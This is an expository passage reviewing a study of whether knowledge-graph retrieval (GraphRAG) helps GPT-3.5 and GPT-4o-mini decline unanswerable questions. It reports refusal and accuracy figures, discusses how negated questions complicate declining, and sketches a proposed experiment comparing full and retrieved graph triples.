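If the graph doesn't settle a question, a careful system should decline to answer. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) tested whether organising the evidence as a graph makes a model better at this. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, questions with five retrieved documents, none of which contained the answer. The baseline put the documents in the prompt as plain text. The alternative used GraphRAG, in which a language model extracts entities and relations from the documents, builds a graph, and summarises groups of related entities.

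Three of the four GraphRAG prompts tested led to fewer refusals than the baseline. With GraphRAG's default prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined only 12.66% of the questions it should have refused. The one prompt that beat the baseline told the model to rely only on the supplied facts and made declining a numbered step. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined 42.66% and GPT-3.5 declined 33%, so both still answered more than half.

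The prompts differ, so the results mix the effect of the graph with that of the instructions. One comparison comes close to separating them, because its graph version used the baseline's instructions, adapted slightly to the graph. That version also declined to answer less often than the baseline, which suggests that turning the documents into a graph did not help and may have hurt. Amamou and colleagues attribute this to the models' overconfidence in what they learned in training.

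GraphRAG did help on questions that required combining several documents, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 55% to as much as 87%. But when the documents contained false facts, GPT-4o-mini answered correctly 71% of the time with plain text and at most 35% with the graph.

This experiment tests how models react to missing evidence. Its questions don't have to contain "not", and a model could handle negation perfectly and still fail. Declining can even be the wrong response to a negated question. If the graph has no triple for Seville hosting the Olympics, a model trained to decline would refuse to list Seville among the cities that have not hosted them, but under the closed-world assumption, Seville belongs on the list. The models tested are also old, and the strongest models of 2026 may decline much more often, with or without a graph.

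### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have tested a current model on the same negated questions with and without facts from a knowledge graph. The closest is Shim and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo with and without their graph, but their graph supplied answers to queries rather than facts for the model to reason about.

A proper test would use matched pairs of negated and non-negated questions, to separate any help the graph gives with negation from the general benefit of having more facts. It would also need to compare giving the model every relevant triple with giving it only the few that a similarity search returns. If the model did well with the complete set and badly with the search results, retrieval would be the problem. Deleting a fifth of the triples and marking the answers against the full graph would show how many wrong answers the missing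 triples add.
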